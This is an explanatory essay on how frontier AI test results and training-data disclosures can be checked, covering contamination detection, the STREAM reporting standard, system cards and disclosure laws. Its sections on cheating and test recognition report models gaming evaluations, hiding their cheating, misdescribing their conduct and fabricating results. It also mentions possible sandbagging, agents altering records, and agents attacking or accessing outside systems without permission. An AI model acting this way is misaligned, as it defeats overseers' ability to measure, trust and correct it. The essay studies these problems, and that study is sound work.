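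New tests are particularly useful for safety. After Claude scored perfectly on the blackmail test, researchers at Anthropic wrote a wide range of new situations and still found AI agents altering records and hiding changes to code. Developers can then train models to behave well in these situations too, so testers have to keep writing new ones.

### Detecting contamination from a model's answers

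Even without access to the training data, outsiders can sometimes show that a model was trained on a test. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the question word for word, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a random one.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an especially convincing version of this method on four base models with public weights. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes it then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these had been in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of a programming test called HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less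 than 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85 to 69, and from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model that can reproduce a question might also have been able to solve it. The lower figure shows how much of the score comes from questions the model did not reproduce, and is not an estimate of its ability.

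Detection works much better for proving contamination than for ruling it out. A developer can train a model not to recite its training data, and a model can benefit from questions that it cannot repeat word for word. General measures of performance do not reveal contamination either. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that training models on test questions raised their scores, often by more than 30 percentage points, while their ability to predict ordinary text stayed about the same. Outsiders also cannot try the detection method on the base versions of most closed models, because developers release only the finished assistants.

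### A confidential search of the data

If an outside evaluator searches the training data, readers don't have to take the developer's word about how much it overlaps with a test. Zhang and colleagues designed a partial version of this check, in which the developer still runs the search. An outside group publishes the test and a search program. The developer runs the program on its own data and returns an overlap figure for each question, and the outside group combines these figures into a published result. The company Writer ran the program and found some overlap with 13 of 27 tests. Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the procedure did not spread because companies had little incentive to take part.

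Under this procedure, outsiders still have to trust that the developer searched all its data, including what it used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An evaluator with confidential access could confirm this and also search for paraphrases, which Spiesberger and colleagues showed to be affordable. Embedding their 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Embedding all of Olmo 3's pre-training data would take at most 100 times as long on the same chips, or less than two days on 1,000 chips. A frontier developer's dataset would be larger, but embedding it would still cost little compared with training the model.

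The evaluator would then have to decide which matches count. An exact copy of a question is easy to judge, but an exercise on flattening a list is harder, so two careful evaluators could publish quite different figures for the same data. They should therefore report exact copies and paraphrases separately, along with the model's score on the questions that had neither.

Even a complete search of the training data doesn't show how much the model gained from it. If the question is important enough, the evaluator could fine-tune the model and its competitors on the same practice material, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, and see whether the difference in their scores disappears. For a safety test, the evaluator should search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for situations like those in the test, whatever their wording, and state publicly whether the developer trained the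 model on them.

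## Do published test reports give outsiders enough to check them?

Finding no test questions in the training data removes one reason to doubt a score, but readers still need to know what the test measured and how the developer ran it. Developers who keep their training data private offer test results as evidence about how safe their models are, so outsiders should be able to use a system card to find mistakes in that evidence.

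Repeating a test would be the surest way to check it, but outsiders can seldom do this for dangerous capabilities because developers often use private questions and versions of the model that they never release. A more realistic aim is for the report to include enough detail for a virologist or a statistician to judge whether the result supports the developer's conclusion.

### What a reader needs to know

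*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a reader needs. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team that wrote it included staff from METR, Stanford and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and consulted 23 outside experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of the standard's 28 criteria.

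Suppose a system card states only that a model scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The table lists the main things a reader would still need to know.

| What the report should state | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The threat: who might misuse the model, and for what | Advice that would help a novice may add nothing to what a trained virologist knows |
| A sample question and answer | Readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment |
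| The version of the model and its active safeguards | An early version may be weaker than the released one, and a refusal may count as a wrong answer |
| The elicitation | Better prompts, more time or a search tool might have raised the score |
| The scoring rule | Guessing helps on multiple-choice questions, and an AI grader may favour answers from its own model family |
| A human baseline, with the people's qualifications, time and tools | Experts might score 40% on the same test, or 90% |
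| The number of questions and runs, and the margin of error | A different set of similar questions might give 50% or 70% |
| What result would have changed the decision | The developer can explain away any score |

A model's score can depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. To illustrate good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that averages 47% under standard conditions. It reaches 64% when it has extra software and more time, and the tester keeps the best of five answers. The higher figure is usually a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, although an attacker may not be able to tell which of the five answers is best. A human baseline needs similar care, because people who have too little time or no reason to try hard will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

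A test may also be informative in only one direction. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability, but if it passes, the developer still has to find out whether it can do the harder things that real misuse requires. In another of the standard's invented examples, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting, and that a higher score would only call for further tests. Deciding beforehand stops the developer from moving the threshold after seeing the score.

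The margin of error is the easiest item to supply. For a test with n questions, of which the model answers a proportion p correctly, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The standard margin-of-error formula gives a margin of about 7 points, and the guidance, which seems to use a slightly more exact method, gives a range from 74% to 89%. A second model that scored 87% might be no better. Short tests are much less precise. A score of 50% on a 33-question test, the length of a private test about biological weapons that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, would have a margin of about 17 points either way.

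McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. That seems too strict. For instance, one criterion requires a forecast of how the model's performance will improve over the next few months, which would help a government prepare but isn't necessary for judging the test. The criteria also cover only the reporting, so a report on a worthless test could satisfy all of them, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was worthless.

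### Three system cards from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. They chose these cards partly because the cards were among the most detailed of their time. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, but before finalising their judgments they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

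No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives: a report describes either human graders or an automated one, for example. Even when Reed and colleagues counted partly met criteria, for any one test Google's card met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's card met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one with long written answers.

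The developers could have improved their reports considerably by copying each other. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. Only Google gave a margin of error, but it was also the only one that left out human scores. Of the 23 criteria that can apply to one test, 16 were met at least in part by at least one card, and eight of those were met in full by at least one card.

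None of the three cards met the other seven. In particular, Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about the risk.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini, which makes the model look better than it should. Better reporting would have prevented this mismatch.

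OpenAI's card shows how much the answer format matters. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from a list, so a reader of the card alone would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement, perhaps because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so there is little reason to think OpenAI was concealing the improvement.

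The comparison covers three cards and one kind of risk, and it is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about any particular card today. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards from December 2025, found extensive safety sections in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5. Across all 100 cards, more than 90% covered technical topics, but often fewer than half covered a given safety-critical topic. A long section can still lack the details an expert needs to check the result.

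The most important missing item is probably an account of what would have changed the developer's decision, because without it a reader can't tell whether the tests influenced the decision at all. For example, OpenAI concluded in its GPT-5.6 system card that all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, have High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. To check those classifications, a reader has to know what evidence would have put a model in a different category.

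The companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they describe how they will manage severe risks, often lack the measurable thresholds that are missing from the system cards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Low scores are unsurprising when a young field is judged by the standards of much older ones. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

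Developers can reasonably reply that the science is immature and that they need to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this. They suggest that a developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and remain free to change its mind and explain why. The developer would lose little except the ability to change its standards unnoticed.

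### Results with and without safeguards

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it refused to give them. The difference matters because people can get around refusals by disguising a request, fine-tuning the model, or stealing a copy of its weights. Readers therefore need a result without safeguards, which shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and a result with safeguards, which shows whether the safeguards work.

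*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the non-profit FAR.AI in early 2025, illustrates this with four models. The researchers first tested the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with multiple-choice questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

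| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers needed both the knowledge scores and the refusals to compare the models' risks, because the knowledge scores alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, and the refusals alone would not have shown that o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro if someone stole its weights. The researchers describe the exercise as a proof of concept. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a stand-in, and knowing textbook chemistry falls far short of being able to make a weapon.

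At that time, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had published results only for versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google had published them only for Gemini with its safeguards on.

Publishing both results also helps readers avoid underestimating a model. Training a model not to refuse can make it less capable, so the version without safeguards may not show the model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI system card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. Readers should treat the higher score as the better estimate of what the model can do.

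### One model, three scores

The scoring rule can matter even more than the safeguards. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that an AI agent completes half the time (eWeek: *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

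METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
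| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule has a fault. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures can make the model look too weak. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

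METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that if METR had published only the figure from its usual rule, readers would have placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. They would have had no reason to suspect that another defensible rule gave a figure six times as large.

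METR still reached a conclusion about safety, judging that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. But it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Readers of METR's post can follow the reasoning but can't check all the evidence.

OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose this kind of relationship, and METR's note is a good example to follow. According to its *How we recommend assessing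 risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free access to their models.

OpenAI also disclosed the problem in its system card, which R&D World quotes as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In this case outsiders could tell from the published reports that the headline number was unreliable, but they did not have enough information to work out a better one.

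Scoring methods also change over time, so a reader comparing system cards could easily mistake a change in grading for an improvement in safety. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test material had changed. It included comparison scores for several older models in the same table, which is the right remedy.

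### Cheating and recognition of tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its cybersecurity capture-the-flag exercises, which have rules about what a model may do. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that all five sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the rates over 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

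AISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because it used another AI model to look for cheating and that model may have missed some. It found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suggests that how a developer trains a model makes a large difference. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. The models often described a forbidden action as allowed when AISI asked about their conduct, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

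A tester can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

An attempt to cheat does not necessarily inflate a published score. AISI's staff read its test records by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found agents using their tools to cheat. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a program the centre built to search its past records for more cases.

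Two system cards could therefore report the same score even if one developer had checked every record and the other had checked none. None of STREAM's 28 criteria deals specifically with cheating, and a later version should add one that does. For any test in which a model can use tools, the tester should report how it looked for cheating, how much it found, and how it scored those runs. Where the scoring rule makes a large difference, the tester should publish the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did.

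A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't show that Sol behaved differently as a result, but it is a reason to read the results cautiously. A model can look safer than it is by behaving well only when it recognises a test, or less capable than it is by doing badly on purpose.

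METR found Sol's misbehaviour fairly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed the cheating and the attempts to conceal it, had told METR about them, and so would probably have noticed something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Readers could not tell from test scores whether a model was well behaved or had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and METR says that even a conventional evaluation before release could not settle the question. A report should at least state whether the testers saw signs that the model recognised it was being tested, so that readers know how much to trust a good result.

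### What testers should keep private

ISED recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they can by default. It makes exceptions for test questions with dangerous content, methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and questions that could leak into later models' training data.

ISED would still let testers share such material with trusted bodies and the developer. For example, a tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards could give the method to a government institute and to the developer, who needs it to fix the weakness, while telling the public only that the method exists and how well it worked.

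To limit leaks, ISED suggests publishing part of a test and keeping the rest private, so that testers can compare a model's scores on the two parts. It adds that testers would have to withhold a large share, because a developer can use even a limited number of published questions to generate many similar ones. The size of that share is still in dispute.

A developer can still show readers a sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question is much less risky than publishing the whole test, and that the developer can black out details such as the name of a pathogen. OpenAI did this in a 2024 study of biological threats. If even a censored question would reveal too much, ISED suggests making up a similar one and explaining how the tester wrote and checked the real questions.

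Elicitation is harder to describe safely, and the details may be commercially valuable. But a developer can usually reveal how long its staff spent on elicitation, whether the model could search the web, and how many attempts it had at each question.

The reasons for secrecy therefore explain only a small part of what was missing from the three system cards. A developer could publish a test's margin of error, the number of virologists who took it, the version of the model tested, and the result that would have changed its decision without contaminating the test or giving terrorists useful information.

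McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out a detail that is too dangerous to publish, without losing marks, if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the system card. The statement needs to be specific. Readers learn something about the quality of the test if the institute writes that it read the prompts and found that they followed good practice, but not if the developer writes only that it shared its results with the institute.

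## What disclosure laws have produced so far

Until recently, reporting margins of error and listing data sources was only good practice for developers. Legislators have now begun to require some disclosure, with separate laws for training data and for tests. California's AB 2013 and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice deal with testing and safeguards. All of them are new, but what developers have published under the data laws already shows how little detail they think will be accepted.

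### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post documentation about its training data on their own website, and must do so again before each substantial update. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

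The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics. Developers have to name the sources or owners and explain what the data is for, what types it includes, and roughly how many data points there are. They must say whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers. The remaining topics are how they cleaned the data, when they collected it, when they first used it, and whether they used synthetic data.

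OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers these topics for all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI wrote that its datasets contain "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" and that it uses both public domain data and data that "may be protected by copyright". On data cleaning, it mentioned "a variety of techniques". An illustrator can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI used her drawings.

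The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to base their own summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which many had apparently been waiting for. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is better organised than OpenAI's, with a numbered heading for each topic, so readers can see which question each answer addresses. But Inflection, a smaller developer, described its sources just as generally, as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

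These summaries may well be legal. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic kept closely to the statute's phrase, "high-level summary". AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's unfair competition law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to bring such cases.

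### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal court to block AB 2013 in a case against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It makes three constitutional arguments.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret can count as property, so xAI argues that a duty to describe its datasets amounts to an unpaid taking. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that the law's reach back to 2022 strengthens this argument somewhat, because developers built some of the systems it covers before they knew they would have to describe the data.

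xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Much of this dispute is about how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is tightly fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which courts examine less strictly. xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.

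In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. (Popular AI dates his order to 4 March, while the Mondaq article dates it to 5 March.) He accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract" because the company had described AI development without showing what was distinctive about its own datasets. On free speech, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied the less demanding intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

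xAI appealed in May, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the summaries help people to compare systems and to see where a system's biases might come from, and that xAI still had not identified a single secret it would have to publish. In September, xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

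The appeal court heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. However, one judge, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. Winning this appeal would give xAI only temporary relief, since Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

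The summaries published so far cause difficulties for both xAI and California. xAI has posted a Californian summary that names broad groups of sources, but it has also published summaries in the EU, where developers must answer more detailed questions. It is hard to see which secret it lost by doing so. California can easily show that such vague summaries take nobody's secrets, but the vaguer they are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone. Requiring more detail would strengthen both California's argument about the public benefit and xAI's argument about trade secrets. A ruling in California's favour would therefore leave open how much a state can make a developer disclose.

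### The EU's form

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Unlike California, the EU provides a form for this, which the European Commission issued in July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. For text, images, audio and video, the developer ticks one of three size ranges. It also answers questions about public datasets, licensed material, other private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, and describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

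The EU duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the office will not audit the data itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

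OpenAI has disclosed more through the form than under California's law. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company reported using more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It said it trained on people's use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings, and used an American government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude. It also named three models that wrote synthetic data for Astra (GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4), but not the other internal and third-party models it used. Naming the three is a gain because a model can pick up traits from the models that wrote its data.

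Elsewhere on the form, OpenAI gave responses that did not answer the questions. The form requires a summary of the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI listed only kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources". It ticked "other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with copyright owners. It gave the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although it was founded in 2015 and told Californians that it started collecting data around 2018. The 2013 date may refer to archives that someone else collected, but readers cannot tell.

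The size ranges are also too wide to be useful. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have to say whether they used a type of source but not how much, so a company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything.

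### Missing and vague summaries

Before enforcement began, the largest developers mostly ignored the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect with only a very brief description of its data in the model card, and that Google did much the same for Gemini 3 in November 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five summaries it reviewed from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed.

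Summaries began to appear as the deadline approached. The one for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its powers. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models needed one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, it had found 80. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs. Part of the increase comes from newly released models, but the timing strongly suggests that developers responded to the threat of fines.

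The number of missing summaries has also grown, to 46. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The count may be too high, because there is no official register and the lab may have missed some summaries when searching for them. The lab also acknowledges that Sol would not need its own summary if it is based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one, and does not differ from it significantly. Four of the missing summaries are for IBM's Granite models, but IBM earned full marks for data in the 2025 Transparency Index, so a missing summary does not always mean that a company is secretive.

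The lab grades each summary on transparency and on how useful it would be to people trying to exercise their rights. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
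| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Anyone can check the omissions the graders describe, though the graders want more disclosure and others might mark less severely. In August, no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not state which version. The archive is divided by date, so knowing the version would let outsiders look up which pages a model could have learned from. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and website owners cannot easily block a crawler without knowing its name. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a method to filter out illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

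The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which was a Saturday.) One set of requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, put their number at about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq gives a figure of more than 30, which may be the total for all the requests, since about ten other companies received questions about safety.

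A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It matters more whether the office also pursues companies that published a summary but left out the websites. If it accepts OpenAI's list of website types, other developers will have no reason to give more detail.

### What the laws on testing require

SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, applies to far fewer companies. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must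 describe what kind of material they removed and why. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act is closely modelled on SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. In the EU, developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's binding rules on models that pose systemic risks. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each such model, but they publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

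| Law | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California) | A summary of the training data on twelve topics | Nothing further |
| Article 53 (EU) | A completed form on the training data | Technical documentation on request |
| SB 53 (California) | A risk framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same as under SB 53 | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
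| Code of Practice (EU) | Summaries, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports |

The leading developers already published system cards before these laws, so it is hard to find anything about their tests that they published only because the laws required it. The summary of a risk assessment that SB 53 requires can be much shorter than a system card, and it doesn't have to include a margin of error, a sample question, or most of the other details that experts need to check a result. The law's main effect is to make it harder for developers to stop publishing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but a large developer that skipped the required report today would be breaking the law if its model was above the computing threshold.

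The new information has mostly gone to officials. California exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from its public records law, and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. In Europe, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office later questioned OpenAI about that incident, and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. It asked because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

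If that report is right, a regulator with the power to demand more information has reached much the same conclusion about voluntary disclosure as outside experts. However, legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The companies' answers are also not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requests improved the quality of the evidence or only increased the amount.

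This makes the two kinds of law difficult to compare. Anyone can read the training-data summaries and see that they are poor. The laws on testing may be working better, or they may have failures that nobody can see.

### Three gaps between aims and results

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the disappointing results of disclosure laws to three gaps: between a law's aims and its requirements, between those requirements and what officials enforce, and between what companies disclose and what changes as a result. All ten authors are at Stanford, and two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, helped create the Transparency Index. The team also writes that it is unclear what practical effect the index's data indicators are meant to have.

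Their analysis of the gap in requirements is the most useful part. They distinguish describing a dataset from giving access to it, and divide access into three levels. Membership access lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the data, subset access provides samples or parts of the data, and full access provides everything. AB 2013 and the EU form require only descriptions. A description can warn people that a dataset contains personal information, but someone who wants to know whether it contains her own information, or a book she wrote, needs membership access, which no current law on the subject requires.

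California's AB 412, which failed in August, would have given copyright owners something close to membership access. The previous December, OpenAI's copyright counsel urged Californian legislators not to make developers tell owners whether their works were in the training data, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025). The counsel argued that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright owners anyway. Such arrangements may suit owners with contracts, such as news agencies, but not illustrators whom no AI company has contacted.

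Enforcement is difficult because outsiders can rarely check a description of training data against the finished model. Nobody can learn by questioning a model whether the people in its data gave consent. Shen and colleagues add that it is easier to confirm that a developer used the data it listed than to show that it left nothing out. A tester has to guess what is missing before searching for signs of it. The Commission has ruled out auditing the data itself, so if a developer omitted an embarrassing source from its EU form, probably only a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a tester's correct guess would expose the omission.

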